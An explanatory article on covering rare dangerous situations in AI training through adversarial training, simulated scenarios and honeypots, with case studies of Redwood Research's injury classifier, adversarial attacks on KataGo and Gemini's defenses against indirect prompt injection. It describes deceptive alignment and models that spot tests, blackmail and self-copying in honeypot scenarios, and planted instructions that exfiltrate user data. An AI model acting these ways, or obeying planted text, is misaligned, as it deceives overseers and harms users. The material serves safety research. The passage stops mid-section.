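# Covering rare dangerous situations in AI training with adversarial training, simulated scenarios and honeypots

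## Why training can miss the situations that matter most

Adversarial training, simulated scenarios and honeypots are ways to prepare an AI model for dangerous situations that its ordinary training would rarely or never include. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which a model fails, then train it to behave well on them. The search alone is called red-teaming, whether people or other models do it. In a simulated scenario, software or another model imitates the tools, files, people or services that the model would deal with in real work. A honeypot is a constructed scenario that gives the model an apparent chance to reach a goal by misbehaving. For example, the model might find emails showing that an engineer plans to shut it down, along with something embarrassing about that engineer. Developers use all of these methods to test and train models.

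The need for such methods comes from the way models learn.

### What a training update can reach

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text, and billions of adjustable numbers, the parameters, determine what it computes. Training runs the model on an example and scores the output with a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. It then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss. This list of slopes is the gradient. The training program moves each parameter a little way downhill and goes on to the next example. For one example x, with θ for the parameters and η for the size of the step:

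θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ, x)

Developers run this cycle in several stages. In pretraining, the examples are ordinary text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted it. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples demonstrate the answers the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. In every stage, x is a situation on which the model actually ran. These situations make up the sampled set, and a situation outside it contributes no term to any update.

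Over a long run these steps push down an average. If D is the distribution from which the examples come, the objective is

minimize over θ: E_{x~D} [ L(θ, x) ]

A situation that appears once in a million examples has a millionth of the weight in the average training loss. Even if its loss is a hundred times the typical loss, it raises the average by about one part in ten thousand, so a tiny improvement in everyday answers outweighs it.

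### When an average is good enough

For many uses this is fine. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a setting low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In his formal version, the goal is for the total shortfall, compared with a well-behaved model, to grow no faster than ρk√T, where ρ is the most damage a single decision can do, k is the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, this bound grows only tenfold, so the damage it allows per decision shrinks. Mathematicians can prove a bound of this form for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, but neural networks do not have convex losses, and Christiano offers only reasons to expect something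 similar for them.

The bound is useful only while ρk is small. A customer-service model that turns rude after an update does a little harm until someone retrains it, but a model that could destroy a hospital's records in one command would do all its harm before the correction starts. Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we would not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines the corresponding goal, high-stakes reliability, as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in deployment. The paper describes two ways a failure can survive training. Inputs in deployment may be unlike the training data, or they may be similar but the failure too improbable to have appeared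 during training.

### The coverage argument, and the reply from generalization

Two models can behave identically on every training example but differently in situations the examples don't cover. Their training losses are equal, so the loss doesn't favor either one. For example, one model might copy itself off a company's servers if it could do so unobserved, while the other would not. If no training example offered that chance, training did not select for the good behavior, even if the developers intended it.

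Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, illustrated the problem on the podcast AXRP in 2021. A developer trains a model on small mazes, rewards it for reaching the end, and always marks the end with a green arrow. "Go to the end" and "go to the green arrow" earn the same reward in every one of these mazes. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the two rules lead to different places, and the model's behavior in training could not have shown which rule it had learned. Hubinger argued that continuing to train the model after release does not remove the difficulty, because the model still has to act in each new situation before it can be corrected, and some actions cause harm that cannot be undone.

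Sampling more situations helps when the dangerous ones are merely rare, though it adds expense. Other dangerous situations can't be used in training at all. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that nobody can train a lethally capable system by letting it act, observing whether it kills its operators, and then assigning a loss. Good behavior therefore has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this "generalization without room for mistakes" and treats it as the central difficulty in giving an advanced AI safe motives. He also describes practical obstacles. Some tasks take months or need infrastructure too expensive to use more than a few times. Some situations, such as a world where cancer has been cured, don't exist yet. Safe test situations also become scarcer as models improve, because a more capable model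 has dangerous options in more places.

However, a neural network uses the same parameters for every input, so an update on one example also changes the output on inputs that never appeared in training. For instance, training a model to be honest about its mistakes in code may well change how it talks about its mistakes in accounting.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make the most forceful case for relying on networks to generalize beyond their training examples. They were answering a slightly different argument, that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more kinds of scheming models than honest ones, but their evidence also bears on coverage. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of 100 million possible problems. Of all the functions that fit those 992 answers, the share that also get even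 half the other sums right is too small to compute with standard tools, yet trained networks generalize to unseen sums. Training can also reach solutions that generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately rewarded a classifier for failing on unseen data, and obtained networks with near-perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on the test. Ordinary training passed close to such networks but arrived at one with 98.5% test accuracy. Wilson (2025), in the position paper *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains successes of this kind by soft inductive biases, roughly a preference for simpler solutions that does not rule out complicated ones.

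Both sides accept that training changes behavior outside the sampled set, but they disagree about whether anyone can rely on that change where a single failure would be a disaster. The addition result supports such reliance less than it first appears to, because the unseen problems were four-digit sums like the seen ones, whereas a situation that offers a model real power differs systematically from training. And 98.5% accuracy, though excellent for a classifier, still means fifteen errors in every thousand. The coverage argument, however, shows only that the loss leaves some behavior open. Concluding that the behavior will be bad requires a further claim about which solutions training tends to find, and Belrose and Pope dispute that claim. They also list as an open question which learned patterns will govern behavior in unfamiliar circumstances. Carlsmith takes the danger seriously but concedes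 that generalizing to an untested situation can be easy. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had it. A model also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable one.

The disagreement has narrowed as models have improved. By November 2025, Hubinger had moved to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he judged most current models to be pretty well aligned, but worried about whether they would behave well in situations that people cannot check. Two months later, his colleague Jan Leike was more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports that a fairly simple set of training material reduced one family of misbehavior, including blackmail, to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward.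 *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) falls somewhere between the two, judging that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

Coverage therefore has to mean the share of dangerous situations a model could meet in use where training makes it behave acceptably. It can learn that behavior from the situation itself during training or generalize it from other situations.

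### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a dangerous situation comes up with probability p each time a model runs, independently of the other runs. The chance that it never comes up in n runs is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If p is one in a million, a developer who runs the model a million times has about a 37% chance of never seeing the situation. Over a billion uses by the public, it would come up about a thousand times.

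A developer who has seen no failures in n trials can use the same formula to work out how high the failure rate p could still be. The limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing no failures is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives pn ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so with 95% confidence the true rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, for series of more than 30 operations, as a reminder that the risk of a complication may be substantial even if nobody has seen it yet.

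| Samples, all clean | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million situation | Upper limit on the failure rate (95%) | Failures this still allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 37% | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 5% | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | practically zero | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Testers would thus need about three times as many clean samples as there will be uses to bring the upper limit down to one expected failure. This holds only if the samples come from the same distribution as the uses, which is not quite true. Hubinger objected on AXRP that the standard mathematical guarantees of generalization rest on this assumption, even though the date advances and the world keeps changing.

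Some failures are far too rare to find by sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires twenty internal features of a model to be active at once, each with probability 1/100. If the features are independent, the joint probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. No tester would see this happen, but someone who understood the network's structure could calculate its probability. The center hopes to make such calculations practical, but in its experiments up to that point they had not outperformed importance sampling, a standard technique that draws suspicious inputs more often and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Other researchers use the most extreme results in a modest sample to estimate failure rates too low to observe.

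### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training starts from a different objective. The average over situations gives way to a maximum:

minimize over θ: max_{x∈X} L(θ, x)

X is the set of all inputs the model should handle. How often an input occurs no longer matters, so training now focuses on the input with the highest loss, even if it is one in a million. Training alternates between an inner step, which searches for the x with the highest loss, and an outer step, which updates θ to reduce that loss.

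The difficulty lies in the inner step. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano shows that the procedure would work with unlimited search. The trainer would run the model in every possible environment, add any catastrophic episode to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until none remained. This process ends if the learner is competent. But the number of environments is exponentially large, so Christiano replaces the exhaustive search with a game. An adversary plays the part of the environment and wins if the model does something catastrophic. Each win becomes a training example for the model and a reward for the adversary. The model proceeds to a real episode only after the adversary has lost N games in a row.

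Adversarial training relies on the hope that failures the adversary cannot produce will not occur in deployment either, but nothing in the mathematics guarantees this. Each failure the adversary finds proves that the worst case is at least that bad, while a search that finds none proves very little about how bad it could be. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team as one more process that generates inputs, with its own probability of producing a catastrophe. The rule of three then applies to the red team too. If its attempts are independent, N clean ones limit its own success rate to about 3/N, but they set no limit on what users, or attackers with more time and money, will find. Ziegler and colleagues therefore claim the benefit on the condition that the attacks sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs. Relaxed adversarial training, which Hubinger (2020) includes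 in several designs in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, makes the search easier by letting the adversary describe a class of situations without producing a concrete input.

Training for the worst case can also reduce ordinary performance. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) observe that training against worst-case perturbations can make a model overly conservative, and they propose an objective between average-case and worst-case performance. An overly conservative chatbot refuses harmless requests, which gives developers a commercial reason to limit worst-case training.

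### What a manufactured scenario has to achieve

A manufactured scenario puts into the sampled set something that ordinary sampling left out. For Hubinger's maze it would be a maze with the arrow in the wrong place. There the two rules earn different rewards, and training can at last select between them. Whether an exercise of this kind buys coverage of real dangers depends on three conditions:

1. Discovery: somebody thought of that kind of situation, or a search found it.
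2. Realism: the model treats the scenario as it would treat the real thing.
3. Transfer: the behavior it learns there carries over to cases that nobody built.

Yudkowsky similarly argued that developers would have to foresee all the problems that will appear in more capable systems, cause them early, and find solutions that still work later. He doubts that anyone will manage it.

The simplest reason developers miss a dangerous situation is that they never think of it. A developer who never noticed that the arrow always sits at the end has no reason to move it. Developers can also know what sort of input they fear but have too many possible inputs to search. More computing power and better attackers help with that second problem, but much less with a category of danger that nobody has thought to look for.

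Realism depends on how the model interprets its surroundings. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In the worst version, which Hubinger described on AXRP as deceptive alignment, a model whose goal is the green arrow works out that it is in training. It walks to the end of the maze so that the developers will leave its goal alone until it is free to pursue it. Adding more mazes then only reinforces the developers' good impression. Realism can also fail without a hidden plan. A model that merely detects implausible names and overly convenient files could learn one habit for staged situations and another for real work.

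People at Anthropic differed in the winter of 2025–26 over how much this mattered in practice. Hubinger saw signs that models were getting better at telling when they were being evaluated, while Leike thought the effect was minor compared with the overall progress. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, the company had found and removed a dataset that caused much of the model's evaluation awareness, and the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. This is decent evidence about one model, but Leike said he could not speak for other companies' models.

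Transfer can fail even when the scenario was well chosen and the model believed it was real. A model trained on many mazes with misplaced green arrows may learn to head for the end of the maze, or it may learn only to ignore green arrows and be led astray just as easily by a red one. Developers usually check for this with a held-out test, in which they keep some scenarios out of training and see whether the good behavior appears there too. The test's value depends on how much those scenarios differ from the training ones. If the same team wrote both sets in the same month from the same list of worries, a pass shows that the behavior transfers between constructed cases, but developers still have to infer whether it will transfer to real ones. Carlsmith proposes studying that last step by analogy, by testing whether good behavior transfers between different kinds of safe input, where failures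 do no harm and developers can try again. He says this is useful only if the model isn't adjusting its behavior to look safe, so the realism condition applies here too.

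## Redwood Research's attempt to remove every injury from generated stories

In August 2021 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI alignment lab, began building a system to write stories in which no character is ever injured. Paul Christiano had proposed the project, which was the first direct test of whether adversarial training can make a language model reliable enough for settings where even one failure is unacceptable. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) set the goal that nobody should be able to find a story opening that gave the system a noticeable chance of producing an injury. Once the team knew of no more failures, it planned to offer a bounty for new ones.

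Redwood Research did not manage to remove every injury from its generated stories. Its system took three sentences of fan fiction and used a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the generator, to write a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, took the whole passage as input and returned a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the new sentence was to describe someone getting hurt. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, for up to a hundred tries. Redwood counted any injury that the classifier let through as a catastrophe.

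The choice of injuries was arbitrary. Yudkowsky (2021) remarked that banning characters from speaking out loud would have posed basically the same problem. The team needed something that ordinary people could recognize but no program could check, and that could happen in thousands of ways. Ziegler and colleagues had in mind a setting where people can examine tens of thousands of outputs during training but not hundreds of millions in use, so a classifier has to replace human review. Their rules defined an injury as any harm to a living person or animal at least as bad as a cut or a bruise, including illness and death. Damage to skeletons and robots didn't count, so the labelers had to ask whether harm to vampires or the Terminator did.

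Unlike the real danger it stands in for, this classifier had no hidden goal that would make it behave better when tested. It let injuries through because it failed to recognize them, so making the scenarios realistic wasn't an obstacle. The experiment tested whether people could find the failures and whether training on those they found would fix others.

### Why the filter could be so strict

A filter can avoid every injury by rejecting every sentence, so the team also measured how much filtering reduced quality. Raters compared filtered sentences with unfiltered ones, and a preference rate of 50% meant no loss of quality. The team chose the lowest threshold at which the lower bound of the preference rate's 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%.

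At that threshold, the system discarded a sentence if the classifier gave it more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury. The classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, including "I will have him" from a passage about a threatening voice on the wind. Raters still preferred the filtered sentences about 49% of the time.

A story can continue in many acceptable directions, so a filter can reject some good continuations without lowering quality much. In the AXRP episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told the host, Daniel Filan, that he would expect filtering to reduce performance more on tasks that require steering toward a particular outcome. In Go, for instance, a player could easily lose if a filter threw out a quarter of the good moves.

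The strict threshold accounted for nearly all of the reliability on ordinary stories. Without a filter, about 2.4% of the generator's sentences introduced an injury. The baseline classifier cut this 800-fold, to an estimated 0.003%, before any adversarial training.

### Contractors, paraphrases and a rewriting tool

The team trained that baseline on 166,210 labeled passages. Injuries are uncommon even in fan fiction, so the team used hand-made rules to find passages likely to involve them. For example, one rule picked out passages where "sliced" appeared near a weapon but not near bread. Three rounds of attacks followed this training.

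In the first, contractors wrote passages from scratch on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage once the score fell below 5%, if they believed it still described an injury. This gave the team 1,492 training examples.

In the second round, the team used GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, to rewrite passages that the classifier had wrongly accepted, with new names and details but the same key events. The team kept only the versions that the classifier still accepted, and people labeled them. Checking a passage is much quicker than inventing one, so this round produced 12,514 examples, but only 21% of them described an injury.

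For the third round, the team built a tool to help contractors rewrite injurious passages to lower their scores. The tool highlighted the words with the most influence on the score, which it found by calculating a gradient with respect to the numbers that represent each word. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements suggested by another language model, sorted by how far each would lower the score. The contractor had to pick one that kept the injury. This round added 4,904 examples.

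Ziegler and colleagues print the log of one such attack. The starting text, in which a narrator expects to search more than a hundred bodies in a single building, scored 0.67. After 15 minutes of substitutions, the score was 0.066. The attacker then added a clause by hand, which raised it to 0.11, and went back to making substitutions. After 23 minutes, the score was 0.002, low enough to pass. By then the binoculars in the opening had become a rifle, the rubble had become overgrowth, and the text no longer made much sense.

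Surge AI, a data-labeling company that supplied contractors, reports that obvious tricks such as euphemisms and double negatives failed, but two others worked well. One was to say that only a certain action could prevent an injury, and then that nobody took that action. For example, Jackie must press the button before the timer runs out or the crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. The other was flowery description, such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood.

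After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the data so far. They removed one ordinary passage for every adversarial one they added, so that any improvement would come from the kind of example rather than the number. Partway through both rounds of human writing, they also replaced the classifier under attack with one trained on the adversarial passages found early on.

People did most of this work because, if a program could pick out the classifier's mistakes, the team could simply add that program to the filter. Shlegeris calls this "no free lunch." A search for mistakes helps most when it uses knowledge that the filter lacks, which here was human judgment about what counts as an injury. The team also tried training language models as attackers, without much success.

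### Twice the search time, the same failure rate

| Measure (95% intervals in parentheses) | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary test passages | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated share of filtered sentences with an injury | 0.0030% (0 to 0.0070%) | 0.0022% (0 to 0.0056%) |
| Minutes to find a failure without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |
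| Minutes to find a failure with the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |

The second row needs a correction, because the system redraws after every rejection. If the classifier rejects nineteen sentences out of twenty after some violent opening, it gets about twenty chances to make a mistake there. Ziegler and colleagues therefore estimated the failure rate as

F = Σ w(x)·c(x, y) / Σ w(x), with w(x) = 1 / p(x)

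where the sums run over the test passages that the classifier accepted, p(x) is the share of continuations it accepts after opening x, and c is 1 if the sentence y injures someone and 0 otherwise. Openings that lead to many rejections count for more.

The baseline and the final classifier each missed two injuries among the 100,033 test passages, including one that both missed, so their estimated failure rates are too close to tell apart. With failure rates this low, it would take about a million labeled passages to distinguish a halved rate from an unchanged one.

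Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, with or without the tool. Each day they worked on a randomly assigned classifier without knowing which it was, and other contractors checked that the passages they found were injurious. The final classifier also caught most of the passages written to get past earlier versions. Passages written to get past the final classifier usually got past the earlier ones too, so most of its remaining weaknesses were already present in those versions and were not caused by the training.

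There was some evidence that robustness transferred. Classifiers trained on only the first round, or the first two, were already harder to attack with the tool, though they had seen no examples made with it. But the tool offset most of the gain from training. An attacker with the tool needed 26 minutes against the final classifier, while one without it needed 20 minutes against the baseline.

### Why the two measures came apart

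The failure rate on ordinary stories is an average, but an attacker needs only one passage that the filter gets wrong. Suppose a passage has 80 words, and each can be kept or replaced with one acceptable substitute. That gives 2⁸⁰ versions, or about 10²⁴. A filter that is wrong about one version in a billion would be wrong about 10¹⁵ of them, and the tool's sorted list of substitutions guides the attacker toward those errors.

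Ziegler also explained the difference to Filan by describing two strategies that a model with a hidden goal could use. It could misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably never do so in training but would eventually do so in use. Or it could wait for a clear sign that training was over. The ordinary failure rate is relevant to the first strategy, and the attacks roughly imitate the change in inputs that would trigger the second. A developer would need good results on both the ordinary failure rate and the attacks.

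Adversarial training might still have improved the ordinary rate, but there was little left to improve, and the attacks produced passages quite unlike normal fan fiction. The classifier also hardly learned to recognize the injuries in those passages. A follow-up, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022), reports that at a neutral threshold of 50%, the classifier called more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages in its validation set harmless, although people had labeled most passages of this type injurious. Training had raised their scores slightly, enough to push many over the 0.2% threshold.

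### What still got through, and the retraction

Most of the failures that contractors found in the final classifier were mild. In one, a woman meets her mother in the afterlife and then sees her father there too, which implies that he has died. In another, a remark suggests that somebody slit a throat the day before. One researcher rated how glaring the injury was in ten passages per classifier, without knowing which classifier each passage had targeted. Injuries in the passages aimed at the adversarially trained classifiers were rated somewhat less glaring. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one rater and ten passages per classifier, and the team soon found a counterexample. After about an hour with the tool, a researcher got the classifier to accept a passage in which a man's heart explodes and he "died instantly."

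After the paper was published, Nate Thomas of Redwood produced a similar example that fooled the classifier in about 40 minutes. Two people talk quietly about flowers and a garden, then a man's eyes explode and he dies, "though not before snapping" a string of advice about patrol vehicles and nighttime spying. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, well below the threshold, though any human reader would notice the death. The blog Astral Codex Ten printed more examples with equally obvious deaths in *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, including one in which a man killed by a brick to the face first recites what reads like an advertisement.

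In September 2022, Ziegler published a follow-up that described the tone of Redwood's original announcement as too positive. The team regretted "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished." Random sampling still found failures, and adversarial training had neither reduced their rate nor removed the most blatant ones. Ziegler declined to call the project a proper negative result, since poor choices in the training process could explain the outcome.

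Quintin Pope, of Belrose and Pope, commented on the post that he had tried the exploding-eyes passage on GPT-3. GPT-3 gave the wrong answer when asked directly but found the injury when told to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that he would expect a different model to get it right, because he had built the passage to fool the original model. He thought it more useful to ask how easily someone with the same tools could find a failure in the new model.

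### What a doubled search time measures

Ziegler told Filan that the contractors relied on a handful of strategies. Because they didn't draw passages at random, the increase from 13 minutes to 26 doesn't imply that the failures halved.

Suppose a contractor knows two tricks and, using both, finds a failure with each every 26 minutes on average, or one every 13 minutes overall. If retraining eliminates one trick completely, the average time per failure doubles to 26 minutes, whether only those two tricks existed or two thousand did. The time would also double if both tricks still worked but took twice as long, and in that case training would have removed no kind of failure.

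Search time therefore measures how long a particular attacker with particular tools needs to find the next failure. It gives almost no information about how many failures remain. It also depends on what the attacker is looking for, since a contractor needed 26 minutes to find a doubtful injury and Thomas needed 40 to find an unmistakable death. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier picking up telltale signs of the team's own attacks and judging text with those signs more strictly. The test could not rule this out, because the final classifier had trained on both methods that contractors then used against it.

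Search time still matters when attackers have limited time, and it is a fair way to compare two classifiers under the same attack. But at one failure every 26 minutes, a thousand hours of work would produce about 2,300 failures, and the search time would have to double eleven more times to reduce that to one. The overlap between the failures different attackers found would have been better evidence of how many remained. The more often people searching independently find the same failures, the fewer others there probably are.

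### What Redwood would have done differently

Ziegler's first regret is that the team asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious. This led them to write passages on the border of injury, so the classifier trained on borderline cases and still missed exploding eyes. He would instead have rewarded contractors for finding the most blatant failures. He also told Filan he wished the team had trained the classifier on a broad definition of injury and judged the final version by a narrower one, to leave a safety margin.

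The second regret is that the team updated the target classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so contractors could repeat a trick long after discovering it. If the team had collected many small batches and trained a new classifier after each, old tricks would have stopped working and contractors would have had to look for new ones. Ziegler hoped that after enough rounds, the only passages left to find would look like ordinary fiction, and the classifier would have to learn about injuries rather than attacks.

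Ziegler's third change would be to use a task where the catastrophe takes skill to cause, such as hacking a data center and feeding its operators false readings. In the injury task, a small classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a larger model would make fewer such mistakes without anyone learning much about alignment. Under Shlegeris's original plan, a miss didn't count if the generator didn't understand the injury either, but the paper's measurements included these misses. A model too weak to hack the data center would almost never do it by accident, and a model able to do it should also be able to learn not to. Ziegler counts this among the main reasons for optimism about alignment.

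Even then, training would have to cover the situations in which a capable model uses its skill. The team next experimented on simpler tasks in which a program could recognize every failure, so that they could attack and retrain models without waiting for people to label the results.

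## Automated attackers in the training loop: Go programs and tool-using agents

In the board game Go, a program can recognize every failure, because the rules determine who has lost. Researchers can therefore replace human attackers like Redwood's with a second AI. The training loop has two steps:

1. Freeze the model and train an attacker against it, rewarding the attacker whenever the model fails.
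2. Freeze the attacker and train the model on the attacks it found, mixed with ordinary training so that the model keeps its general skill.

Researchers then return to step 1 with the retrained model. If vₙ is the model after n rounds and aₙ is the attacker trained against it, one round looks like this:

aₙ ≈ the attacker a with the highest P(a beats vₙ)

vₙ₊₁ = vₙ after further training, partly against aₙ

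The attacker only approximates the inner maximum in the worst-case objective, since its training may miss better attacks. Playing vₙ₊₁ against aₙ shows whether the model can now handle an attack it has already met. To learn whether it can handle others, researchers have to train a new attacker against vₙ₊₁, and the results of the two tests can be very different.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

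Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Its strength depends on the number of visits, which is roughly how many positions it examines before each move. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

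Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers that could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters. Untrained attackers would lose nearly every game to the full program, so training started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attackers began to win. Only the attackers learned from these games. When they searched ahead, they used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

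The resulting attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

A new attacker trained against the patched program found a deeper weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took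 about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The attacker otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the cyclic attack from the attacker's game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

Go should be a good setting for robustness training. FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind much of this work, explains in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that it chose the game because it expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. These programs are built to withstand an opponent, and they can use search to check their moves. Training games also have the same board and rules as real matches, so unrealistic scenarios cannot explain why a defense fails.

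### Three defenses and the attackers that beat them

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. He later added positions found by online players, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

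Tseng, McLean and colleagues repeated the test in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), using later networks with more than twice as much of this training. Against the December 2023 network, a new cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and, according to FAR.AI's summary *Beyond the Board*, 27% at 65,536. Another attacker, which did not use rings, set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because the rules prohibit repeating an earlier position. This "gift" attacker was trained with 6% as much computing power as KataGo and won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training data in February 2024. A further cyclic attacker, which used a bigger, oblong ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

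Wu had been adding a small number of positions to the training of a program meant mainly to play strong Go. Tseng and colleagues made robustness the priority and trained the program and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself until its results stopped improving. Then the attacker trained against the new version. Each version, given 256 visits, soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on. It also beat the older attackers.

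The ninth version still lost 42% of games to the final attacker at 65,536 visits, even though the attacker's total training had used only 26% as much computing power as the program's. The researchers also trained a separate attacker, which started from an early, non-cyclic one and never trained against the intermediate versions. Its training used less than 5% as much computing power as the program's, yet it found another cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had provided some protection.

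The third defense used a different kind of network. KataGo's convolutional network analyzes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods, and Wu had suggested that it might determine whether a group was safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but at 65,536 visits it lost 78% of games to an attacker fine-tuned against it. The original attacker, which had never played against such a network, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

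The table gives the share of games that attackers won, with the defending program's visits in parentheses.

| Defense | Attackers already known | Attackers trained on the defended program |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | 0% | 100% (no search), 96% (4,096) |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| Hand-picked positions, later networks | 0% | 91% (512), 65% (4,096), 56% (65,536) |
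| Nine rounds of the loop | Low single digits | 81% (512), 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

A weak attacker can also make a program look safer than it is. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against the versions they trained on, but the final attacker beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

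Adversarial training did increase the computing power Wang and colleagues needed for each gain in win rate against KataGo, and they think much more of it might make exploiting KataGo impractical. They also found that breaking a ring by moving a single stone alters the activity of a few channels in one layer of the network, and that adversarial training altered the activity of those channels in a similar way. The network had apparently learned something about rings, though not enough to recognize the next variant.

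Since the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that practices against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, so the opponent doesn't exploit the mistake. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolution with a transformer against the original cyclic attacker, but a known attacker is an easier test than a new one. KataGo's main training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026. The project reports that they are stronger and more efficient, but its updates through September mention no test against cyclic attackers.

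### Planted instructions and the Gemini tests

Language-model agents face attackers too. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize new email, and one message might contain an instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. This is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the agent was only supposed to read. Such attacks work because models do not reliably separate their user's instructions from other text.

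Google DeepMind built automated attackers for this problem and used them in developing Gemini 2.5. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, define the best planted text x* as

x* = argmax over x: E_{u,d} [ success(u, d, x) ]

Here u is the user's request and d is the private data. The attacker knows neither in advance, so one text has to work across many conversations. Success is 1 if the model includes the private data in a call to a particular function, and 0 otherwise, so a program can score the attack.

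The team generated conversations involving many tools, inserted into them attacks that had worked, and produced responses that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. It trained Gemini on these responses and also used reinforcement learning. The tests of transfer excluded functions that attackers exploited in training. For example, the email function was in the training set, while the calendar function was held out.

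Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded on 92% of 1,799 test prompts against that model, but on only 18% against Gemini 2.5. The prompts involved five tools that the adversarial training had not included, so the defense had transferred to new tools. The team then ran its attackers against Gemini 2.5 itself. Two of the methods used a model to write and revise persuasive text. One of these explored several branches, and the other used a critic. A third method added random strings to a plain request. The table shows how often the best text from each method obtained a passport number.

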